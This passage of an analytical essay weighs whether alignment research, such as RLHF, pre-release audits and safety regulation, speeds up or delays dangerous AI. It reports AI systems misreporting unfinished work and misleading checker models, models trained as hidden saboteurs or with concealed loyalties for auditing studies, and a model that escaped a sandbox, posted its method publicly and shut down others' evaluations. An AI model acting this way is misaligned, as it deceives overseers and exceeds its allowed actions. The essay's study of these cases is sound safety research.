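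### Fixes that make hidden problems worse

The alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed with much of Wei Dai's conclusion but gave a different reason. He worried that the usual ways of solving legible problems make the illegible ones worse, and his main example was RLHF. Human raters reward outputs that look good to them, so a model may learn to hide its faults as well as avoid them. He wasn't very worried that progress on legible problems would give people unfounded confidence and use up the time left.

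Wei Dai asked Wentworth why he didn't worry about both. Wentworth said he distrusted arguments that an obvious improvement is bad because people will respond to it badly. The usual answer to such arguments is that "good things are good". Wei Dai pointed out that people who work on capabilities could say the same, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and capable, and a more capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth replied that capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing, so the harm depends much less on other people's mistakes.

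Wentworth's mechanism doesn't depend on whether leaders wait. In the first table, a developer that deploys in year 5 regardless gains 4 points of safety from fast research on the legible problem. If the fix also raised the illegible risk by more than 4 points, the research would make deployment more dangerous without changing its date. The method researchers use therefore matters, because a fix that prevents a fault can be safe when one that only keeps people from noticing it is not.

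Ryan Greenblatt described something like this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). In his experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it. They left out difficult parts of large tasks, claimed to have finished, and sometimes wrote reports that misled other AI systems checking their work. He suspected the main cause was training that rewarded the wrong behaviour on hard-to-grade tasks. He relied largely on his own unusually difficult tasks and did not compare models with and without a particular alignment method. His account makes Wentworth's mechanism more plausible but does not show how large the effect is.

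Another argument is that researchers have to start with legible problems. Wei Dai attributes it to Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and has defended it as a step towards methods for more capable systems. Aligning today's models is a legible problem, but working on it may teach researchers what they need for the less legible problem of aligning systems that people can no longer easily supervise. Wei Dai doubts that the two problems are so closely connected, and asks whether researchers could instead work on problems that are even less legible. His reply is weaker for problems that can't be studied without the earlier work, because researchers who refuse to do that work also give up the later solution.

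### Which problems companies will notice by themselves

One reader thought that many safety researchers already followed Wei Dai's logic, and cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagined a company that is close to deploying an AI powerful enough to transform the world and is handling alignment as sensibly as it can, and asked what research he could do now to improve its plan. The reader interpreted this as a search for problems that companies don't yet see but will by the time they deploy, so that solutions are ready when they look for them.

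If this interpretation is right, Shlegeris and Wei Dai agree that researchers should look beyond the problems companies see today, but they disagree about whether companies will notice the rest in time. Shlegeris's approach works if growing capability exposes the important problems, while Wei Dai expects many philosophical problems to stay hidden until it is too late. The two also start from different assumptions about deployment. The company in the talk must deploy its system because a less careful rival may otherwise cause a catastrophe, so better solutions make deployment safer but don't make it happen sooner. Shlegeris later said that he had been too relaxed about this plan, which he thought would carry a 10–20% chance of AI takeover if companies followed it within ten years.

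In April 2026, Greenblatt expected companies to fix the faults that are easy to notice, since these also get in the way of commercial work. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the faults he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually eliminated. But he thought it very likely that similar faults would persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about them. If he is right, outside researchers who work on the easily noticed faults add little safety and bring deployment forward only a little, because companies would soon have fixed those faults anyway.

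Wei Dai replied to Greenblatt with an example of a problem that such fixes could leave behind. Companies hope to hand alignment research over to AI systems, but the systems may not try very hard, which people can notice even on easy tasks, or they may try hard and not be good enough. If companies fix the first problem, their systems will seem well aligned and people will be more willing to rely on them, but the systems may still produce solutions to hard alignment problems that are wrong but look right to everyone, including the systems themselves.

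## The case that the speed-up is small or worth accepting

Many alignment researchers accept that their work can bring powerful AI sooner, but think it does so by days or weeks and that the results are worth the lost time. RLHF is the best test of this view because people on both sides have given numerical estimates of its effect. RLHF's main defender is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models.

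### From a safety project to ChatGPT

A language model starts out as what Huyen (2023) calls a "completion machine". Its developer trains it on a lot of text to predict what comes next, so it can complete "How are you in French is" with "Comment ça va". It can imitate almost any kind of writing, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Developers usually improve it first with supervised fine-tuning, training it to imitate good answers. For RLHF, they then ask people to compare several of the model's answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and adjust the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that this stage aims to produce outputs people like and find useful, rather than to imitate the web.

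Christiano began working on RLHF full-time at OpenAI in 2017. As he recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), most researchers he talked to thought training AI with expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in the method's deeper problems, such as the fact that people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences. He wanted to get the simple version working so that others would help fix these problems. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. He left in early 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

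### Christiano's defence

Two months after that release, Christiano answered critics who thought RLHF had hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI more profitable. He said RLHF wasn't yet very important to revenue, because supervised fine-tuning worked nearly as well and developers had cruder ways to fix obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but argued that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it.

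He also argued that the progress safety researchers cause by accident should generally be a small part of the total. They are a small fraction of the people in AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person in a crowded field adds less than the one before. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

Christiano thought it unwise to slow AI down by holding back RLHF and leaving AI bad at doing what people want, even if this would work. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. That may keep taxes low, but it doesn't reduce the harm each tax causes.

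Holding back would create an overhang, because people would underestimate existing models for longer and then invest more abruptly once they realised their mistake. Christiano would rather companies were already spending $10 billion on a training run when they reach transformative AI than $1 billion, because at $1 billion they could still scale up very quickly. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous and show the faults they want to study, so he values a year of delay before then less than a year afterwards. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

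Christiano argues that researchers need basic fixes before they can work on harder problems. It is hard to interest people in a speculative failure of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF, and researchers learn more from a working system than from an argument about one. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques. In "debate", for example, AI systems argue with each other and a human judges them, so the systems still have to learn from expensive human feedback. Christiano adds that a safety community that avoided everything useful to companies might never learn to put its ideas into practice.

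He disagrees with Wentworth's worry that RLHF makes hidden problems worse. He accepts that some bad outputs look fine, but argues that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or have a weak judge train a model and a stronger judge check the results, which gives them realistic examples of deception to study. He also doubts that companies without RLHF would look for a deeper solution, and thinks they would probably find another superficial one.

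Christiano doesn't think all RLHF research is worthwhile. He wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, such as wrong answers that human judges can't easily detect.

Christiano himself pointed out a weakness in the argument about prerequisites. The methods he hoped to build on RLHF mostly didn't work with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He had expected them to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. On this argument, RLHF was still a useful first step, but developing it early had much less benefit.

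### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought the work put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top ten.

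Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He believed that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. In his view this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. When Christiano called the figure unreasonable, Habryka defended it in three steps:

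1. He guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023.
2. He guessed that this total varies by about 50% with market conditions and products, and that products such as ChatGPT account for half of the variation. That makes $50–125 billion.
3. Ten billion dollars is 8–20% of that amount, which he thought was reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano's first objection was that many other things had also influenced investment, such as Google's decisions and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He thought that if each of them mattered as much as Habryka claimed ChatGPT did, their combined effect would be far larger than any plausible variation in investment. He later noticed a flaw in this objection. Independent causes partly cancel out, so a hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion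 would together typically move it by √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion.

Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2–5%. They still disagreed about what effect the money would have.

| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Increase in total investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
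| Earlier arrival due to the money | 1–2 weeks | about 3–10 weeks |
| Earlier arrival due to the whole release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's estimate of 3–10 weeks is Christiano's figure multiplied by three to five. Habryka expected much of the new money to go directly into building general AI, and he had long guessed that a dollar spent there speeds up its arrival ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. Christiano thought the speed-up would be less than a week if the extra investment lasted only one year.

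The rest of Habryka's estimate comes mostly from racing. He thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition. He also thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the companies then leading the field, and that their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. Another reader answered that large companies often support regulation because they can afford its costs more easily than smaller competitors.

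One reader thought Habryka's total was too high. If four large technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI, and each employee cost $900,000 including equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people for AI alone. The reader guessed that the major companies spent closer to $50 billion in total. Adding $10 billion to that would be a 20% increase, which Christiano's conversion rate would turn into 8–10 weeks. But Habryka derived the $10 billion as a share of the larger total, so that figure should shrink too. The number of weeks depends on Habryka's percentage, which is a guess about how much one product matters.

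These are estimates for ChatGPT, and RLHF deserves only some of the credit or blame. A rough formula for its part is

effect of RLHF = effect of the release × share due to RLHF × share that nobody else would have supplied

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. If nobody else would have supplied RLHF in time, his figures imply that it brought powerful AI forward by at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano thought that supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If we represent his view by supposing that RLHF deserves 20% of the credit and that others would have supplied half of that anyway, his estimate of 1–4 weeks for ChatGPT becomes about one to three days for RLHF. Their estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of four to eight, but these estimates for RLHF differ by a factor of at least 20 to 40.

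### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, partly on the model's own answers that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. In side-by-side comparisons Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released when the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved.

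Another reader had tried to hold dialogues with text-davinci-002 and found the results unimpressive, but ChatGPT seemed clearly better to them within a day of its release. The comparison is also less favourable to Christiano because the older model had already learned from human ratings. A small gap between the two models therefore suggests that the final reinforcement learning step added little, not that human feedback as a whole did. OpenAI may also have changed other parts of the training.

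In February 2023 Microsoft accidentally provided another test when it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, argued with users and threatened some of them. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI before OpenAI applied RLHF to it, then rushed it out to beat Google. Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that this matched some of his own suspicions, and Gwern later wrote that his guess had proved right. Habryka concluded from Bing that a company using the next best method after RLHF gets an "economically unviable" product.

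One reader suggested why Bing and the earlier comparison might support different conclusions. RLHF may improve good answers only a little but prevent many bad ones, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers. Tests with ordinary questions would not show this benefit. If the reader is right, RLHF affects the acceptance date more than the capability date.

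Bing was a poor experiment, though. A reader noted that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though Google hadn't used RLHF on LaMDA either. Microsoft had probably done its supervised fine-tuning badly. Its chatbot also used a newer model and read search results, which users deliberately filled with text to influence it. An article in Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft had tried to reuse an existing RLHF system with a newer model and it hadn't worked, which is the opposite of Gwern's explanation.

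The Bing chatbot supports Habryka's claim that RLHF made chatbots better products, but it is also evidence that companies would have released chatbots without RLHF. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. Microsoft released it anyway, and responded to the bad publicity by limiting the chatbot rather than withdrawing it.

### Whether others would have done the work

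Christiano argued that somebody at OpenAI would have used RLHF even without his project. He thought Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have refused to work on RLHF if people had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. As evidence that RLHF would have been developed anyway, Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's circle. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but many of Anthropic's staff came from OpenAI.

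The AI safety company Conjecture criticized the argument more broadly in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023). Conjecture holds that a market finds obvious improvements quickly only if many well-informed people compete to find them. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier, and they were under little commercial pressure. Conjecture adds that if every alignment researcher justifies their work by saying others would have done it anyway, the small accelerations will add up.

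This is a good objection to individuals using the argument. Suppose two teams are each a month from finding a method that nobody else would find for two years. Each can truthfully say that if it alone stopped, the method would be delayed by a month at most, but if both stopped, the delay would be two years. Researchers in the same community who read the same arguments are in this position, because they can decide together.

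But the objection doesn't touch Christiano's other claim, that safety researchers as a group contribute little to capabilities. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, one participant estimated the group's effect using three quantities:

- *A* is the number of researchers working on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers.
- *B* is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, as a share of what the same person would achieve by working on capabilities directly.
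- *C* is the harm from speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month.

While safety researchers do a month of safety work, they advance capabilities by *A* × *B* months. If a month of capabilities progress does *C* times as much harm as a month of safety work does good, the harm is *A* × *B* × *C* times the benefit. The participant suggested 1–10% for *A*, 10% for *B* and 10 for *C*, which gives a harm of 1–10% of the benefit. The participant's own estimate was about 1%, after allowing for other things that speed up AI, such as better chips.

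If these figures are right, researchers shouldn't give up much good safety work to avoid side effects. The participant added that avoiding 30% of possible topics would reduce the results by more than 30%, because everyone would crowd into the remaining topics.

The conclusion depends mostly on *B*. The participant thought many people in the safety community would put it nearer 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work. With *A* at 1% and *C* at 10, a *B* of 1,000% would make the harm as large as the benefit. An average value of *B* can also mislead someone choosing a project. If RLHF caused most of the acceleration that has ever come from alignment research, *B* was far above average for RLHF and far below it for nearly everything else. The participant's estimate is therefore more reassuring about an ordinary safety project than about one that might speed up AI as much as RLHF did.

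### Whether small gains compound

Conjecture also argued that a small gain in capabilities now causes a large one later, because progress is roughly exponential until a line of research runs out. It illustrated this with a graph in which a slight increase makes the first lethal AI arrive much sooner.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the "small" increase on the graph would move the field ahead by a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe. He added that exponential growth doesn't magnify a gain when people measure it in time. In its answer, Conjecture gave the example of a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year. The example works better with a starting total. If the total is $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year, then after ten years it is about $632 billion with the discovery and $619 billion without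 it. The extra $2 billion has become more than $12 billion, but it is still 2% of the total, and the time saved is still

ln(1.02) / ln(1.20) ≈ 0.11 years, or about 40 days

Investment reaches every later level 40 days early, whether that level is one year away or twenty. The same is true of any growth curve, even one steeper than an exponential, if the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. In that case, an early gain moves the field to where it would have been 40 days later.

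Conjecture's graph doesn't support its claim, but the claim could still be true. If a breakthrough permanently raises the rate of progress, for instance by bringing in new companies that stay, it saves more time the further away dangerous AI is. A rate 1% higher saves about five weeks over ten years and ten weeks over twenty. The effect can also be smaller than 40 days, because building chip factories and training new researchers takes time and doesn't speed up in step with the models.

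### Whether closing an overhang helps

Christiano's overhang argument relies on such slow processes. In the discussion with Conjecture, a participant supposed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. People would lose a year at today's level of capability and get half a year back at a higher level, closer to the danger. The net loss is

1 × (value of a year now) − 0.5 × (value of a later year)

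If later years are only as valuable as years now, faster alignment progress now causes a net loss equivalent to half a year. If they are twice as valuable, the net loss is zero, and if they are three times as valuable, faster progress now is beneficial. Later years might be twice as valuable if researchers can then study realistic failures and governments take the risk seriously.

Schulman similarly told Patel that he hoped companies would keep releasing slightly better systems, because holding them back could lead to a "big buildup in potential energy". Whether early deployment makes later progress more gradual also depends on what causes takeoff.

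Conjecture replied that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering a new capability. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said that a small circle of players of the game AI Dungeon knew the trick for years, and that companies began training models to use it only after it became widely known. Conjecture believed this delay slowed progress drastically. A participant doubted this account, and thought that researchers at AI companies had often discussed the idea and that it spread when models became good enough to benefit from it.

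Conjecture is right that removing an overhang adds capability, but as Shah pointed out, Christiano had said so himself. Conjecture and Christiano disagree about whether the slower progress later makes up for the faster progress now. Another participant said it clearly would if somebody was almost certain to close the overhang eventually and closing it early didn't attract money or ideas that sped up later progress. ChatGPT seems to fail the second condition. By Christiano's own account, it closed a gap between what models could do and what people thought they could do, and this led to a surge of interest in AI.

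By this point the two sides were closer than their posts suggest. The participant who put numbers on the overhang thought faster progress had been beneficial until about the time of GPT-3 and was probably harmful by 2023. Conjecture agreed there had been a turning point but placed it around GPT-2. Where someone places the turning point depends on how soon they expect dangerous AI. Christiano's forecast in late 2023 was a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, according to Patel in *Paul Christiano*. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years has few later, more valuable years ahead, so the overhang argument gives them little reason to accept faster progress now.

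### What happened after ChatGPT

In early 2023, an analyst estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Habryka hadn't expected such fast growth, and raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. Companies have since increased their spending on AI enormously. This increase would be expected on either man's account, so it doesn't settle the argument. Habryka argues that ChatGPT started a race, while Christiano argues that the models were improving anyway and investors were bound to notice.

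Microsoft would probably have challenged Google in search even without ChatGPT. By its own account, it saw OpenAI's new model in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and the model inspired it to explore adding such a system to Bing. ChatGPT may have made both companies hurry. But OpenAI released the new model as GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and Christiano had predicted that the public would realise how good models were by then at the latest.

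If he was right, ChatGPT moved the surge of interest forward by at most about 15 weeks. If half of such a gain lasts, as the participant guessed, powerful AI would arrive about seven weeks sooner, which is more than Christiano's estimate and slightly less than Habryka's. That figure covers the whole release, so RLHF's part would be smaller. If RLHF accounts for between a fifth and a half of the effect, it brought powerful AI forward by roughly one and a half to four weeks, or less if others would soon have supplied it.

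This calculation assumes that GPT-4 would have had the same effect on competition as ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought in companies that would otherwise have stayed out, or made existing ones permanently less cautious, the effect would keep growing, and an estimate based on a single jump would be too low.

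## The case that alignment progress delays dangerous deployment

Alignment researchers look for faults in AI systems, and a developer that learns of a serious one has a reason to wait. Better alignment might also draw customers away from unsafe systems, give governments something to require, and take up staff and computers that would otherwise go into making AI more capable. RLHF, however, is a way of fixing faults, and even its main defender accepts that it brought powerful AI slightly closer.

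### Finding faults before release

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it and on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, better tests should delay some dangerous models. Wei Dai similarly hopes that leaders who understand a problem will wait for a solution.

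Researchers can't easily tell how good an audit is by running it on ordinary models, because nobody knows what faults those models have. They therefore run it on model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular fault, and check whether the auditor finds it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent tried to provoke bad behaviour, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all five models correctly, was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs, and said he "would try hard to block broad deployment".

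On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but its summary and average scores obscured this evidence because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The test was also fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. The best extra tool, which used a second AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue, raised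 this to 58.0%.

The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Better tools find more faults, but they may miss those that a model has learned to hide well. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the investigator would raise a false alarm.

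Neither study reports a changed release decision, because the researchers built the faulty models only to test the audits. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of customers in April 2026, is a more realistic case. According to the model's system card, a document describing its tests, Anthropic kept an early version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. They found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after this internal deployment, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

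Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes another audit that missed a misaligned model. Researchers had trained the model to start inserting bugs into code only after it had used the same memory file in several sessions. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the problem, and audits had caught the misaligned models in earlier exercises of this kind.

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* links this to the danger of cyberattacks, not to an alignment audit. OpenAI is a clearer case. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*.

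Developers are also making their tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that puts a new model into realistic conversations to estimate how it will behave after release. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, reports that the method predicts rates of misbehaviour substantially better than the alternatives when those rates change by a factor of at least 1.5. Models also suspect they are being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use, which isn't true of traditional tests.

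A better test can also bring deployment forward, because the model may pass it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden fault, and will deploy it only if that chance falls to 1% or less. If the test never raises a false alarm, a clean result has the following effect.

| Share of faulty models that the audit catches | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
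|---|---|
| 35% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

Only the best audit persuades this developer to deploy. A developer that accepted a 15% chance would have deployed without an audit, so an audit could only delay it. Better tests therefore delay developers that would otherwise have deployed, and can lead those that would have waited to deploy sooner.

### When the safe system is just as good

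If safe systems worked as well as unsafe ones, customers would have less reason to buy the unsafe ones. Whether they do depends on how much money or performance developers lose to the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures it as

tax = general test score before safety training − score after it

By this measure, a model whose score falls from 80% to 77% has a tax of three points, and the tax is negative if the score rises. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning models without the tax, counts only losses, so the lowest possible tax is zero.

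*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it costs little capability and is easy to add to their existing training. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe a market where the tax might disappear altogether. Few people would buy a self-driving car that wasn't both capable and safe, so a carmaker can't gain much by neglecting safety. Their economic model represents safety as

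*s* = *A* × *X*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *s* is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, *X* is the compute it spends on safety, and *p* is the system's performance. *A* and *α* describe how much safety the compute provides, and *θ* is the size of the tax. A developer that doubles performance has to multiply its safety compute by 2^(*θ*/*α*) to stay equally safe. If *α* is 0.5, the developer needs four times as much safety compute when *θ* is 1, twice as much when *θ* is 0.5, and no more when *θ* is 0. As the tax nears zero, developers have less to gain from skimping on safety.

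Customers face a similar choice. Suppose an unaligned AI agent saves a business $100 a day but does $3 of damage, while an aligned one saves the same amount but does only $1 of damage. The business will prefer the aligned agent if the alignment tax is below $2 a day. But it will count only the damage it pays for. If the unaligned agent also has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, most of that loss would fall on other people, as in Krueger's ditch of danger. Customers will therefore favour systems with fewer everyday faults, which may not be the systems least likely to cause a catastrophe.

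The alignment tax seems to be falling, though probably not to zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the more effective safety training also reduced a reasoning model's general ability more. Newer methods still caused a loss, but only a slight one. *Alignment Pretraining* reports only a marginal loss from adding synthetic text to a model's training data. Anthropic found that attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as attempts to misuse its predecessor, and that the newer model did not refuse harmless requests more often.

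Even if the alignment tax fell to zero, some people would still want an unsafe system. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares four widely used models with copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can change them to make such a copy while keeping most of the model's abilities, so a criminal with the weights can have a model that is both obedient and capable.

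The argument is strongest for customers who would otherwise use an unaligned system. Other customers use no agent because they don't trust any, and a cheap, aligned agent gives them a reason to start. Autonomous AI then spreads sooner, although the systems people use are safer.

### Rules that require the best safeguard

Once researchers have shown that a safeguard works, a government can require it. Amodei wants laws that require testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. He also suggests blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more to developers that lack a proven safeguard, though this version of the argument has no clear proponent.

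Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". When researchers develop a better audit, developers may have to use it without any change in the law. If the new audit takes eight weeks instead of two, it could delay a release by six weeks, or by more if it reveals a fault.

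Amodei's proposed law would instead block a model until alignment methods have improved by a specified amount. This block would act like a developer's acceptance threshold, so faster progress would lift it sooner. Alignment progress could still cause a delay overall if governments pass such a law only once they believe developers can comply with it.

Safeguards can also spread without a law. Amodei says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He calls this strategy a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to do the same, and that its safety standards are still far too low. If he is right about the standards, a law based on them could allow dangerous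 systems.

### Staff and compute that go to alignment

Jensen and colleagues assume that a developer uses each unit of compute for either performance or safety. If its total compute is fixed, using more of it for safety slows the growth of its systems' capabilities. Nobody prominent seems to defend alignment research mainly as a way to slow capabilities, but the effect could be real.

In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving "over 100 more", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, read Amodei's essay as saying that a significant number of these employees had been doing capabilities research. Because these figures are headcounts and include security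 staff, they don't show what share of Anthropic's staff or compute goes to alignment.

A rough calculation shows how much the share matters. If a developer's compute grows fourfold each year and it always spends a share *f* on alignment, the compute left for capability reaches any given level later by

ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln 4 years

The estimated delay is about 8 days if the share is 3%, four weeks if it is 10%, and three months if it is 30%. The real delay would be shorter if some alignment work also made models more capable, or if the money and people would not otherwise have gone to capabilities research.

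But this delay comes from spending on alignment, whether or not the spending achieves anything. If a breakthrough let Anthropic reach the same level of safety with half the staff, the other half could return to capabilities research. Faster alignment progress also makes Anthropic less likely to extend the six-week delay in training its next model, which Amodei said it would do if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

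### If the early system is safe

Another argument is that successful alignment can't bring dangerous AI sooner, because the system that arrives early isn't dangerous. Few people would defend it in this simple form. One reader made a more modest claim about overall risk, telling Critch that more obedient AI could be worth having even if it shortened timelines.

The argument is partly true by definition. If alignment "succeeds" only when a system never does serious harm, then a system that does serious harm can't count as a success. But a developer has to decide whether to deploy before it knows whether alignment has succeeded. Suppose fast research leads it to deploy in month 18 with a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, and slow research leads it to deploy in month 36 with a 20% chance. The chance that a dangerous system is in use is then higher with fast research between months 18 and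 36, and higher with slow research after that. Faster progress makes a dangerous deployment less likely in this example, but if one happens, it happens sooner.

Better alignment may also lead people to trust a model more than they should. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released on almost every measure, yet thinks it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Because the model seemed reliable and well aligned, Anthropic's staff used it widely, often with more access and less frequent checks than earlier models.

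The failures were rare but sometimes serious. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secure computer and message the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions, and changed the training in response. It judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for previous models.

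A simple formula shows how a better-aligned model can do more damage:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × harm per failure

If alignment halves the failure rate, but people give the model five times as many tasks and each failure does twice as much harm, expected harm rises fivefold. The failure rate would have to fall by a factor of ten to keep expected harm constant. The case shows that a developer can deploy its best-aligned model widely before finding the model's worst faults. It doesn't show that alignment progress alone made the model more dangerous, since Anthropic attributes the extra risk mainly to the model's greater capability and the new uses this allows.

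### Finding faults and fixing them

The five arguments concern different kinds of progress.

| Argument | Kind of progress | Likely effect on dates |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests expose faults | Finding faults | Delays faulty models that developers would have deployed, but may hasten models that pass |
| Safe systems replace unsafe ones | Fixing faults | Delays unsafe systems, but spreads autonomous AI sooner |
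| Rules require proven safeguards | Both | Delays developers that must do more, but lifts blocks sooner |
| Alignment takes up staff and compute | Neither, since the delay comes from spending | Delays more capable systems while the spending lasts |
| The early system is safe | Fixing faults | Makes dangerous deployment less likely, but sooner if it happens |

The best reason to expect alignment progress to delay deployment is that it helps researchers find faults, but how long the delay lasts depends on how fast they can fix them. In the first section's example, the fault found in month 30 set back the developer with slow alignment research by two years. If that research were twice as fast, the setback would be one year.

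But the faster developer deploys in month 18, so if an audit finds the same fault in month 30, the warning comes a year too late to prevent deployment. Developers also need to find faults sooner, or faster fixes could bring a dangerous system into use early.

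## Whether unsolved alignment problems hold up deployment

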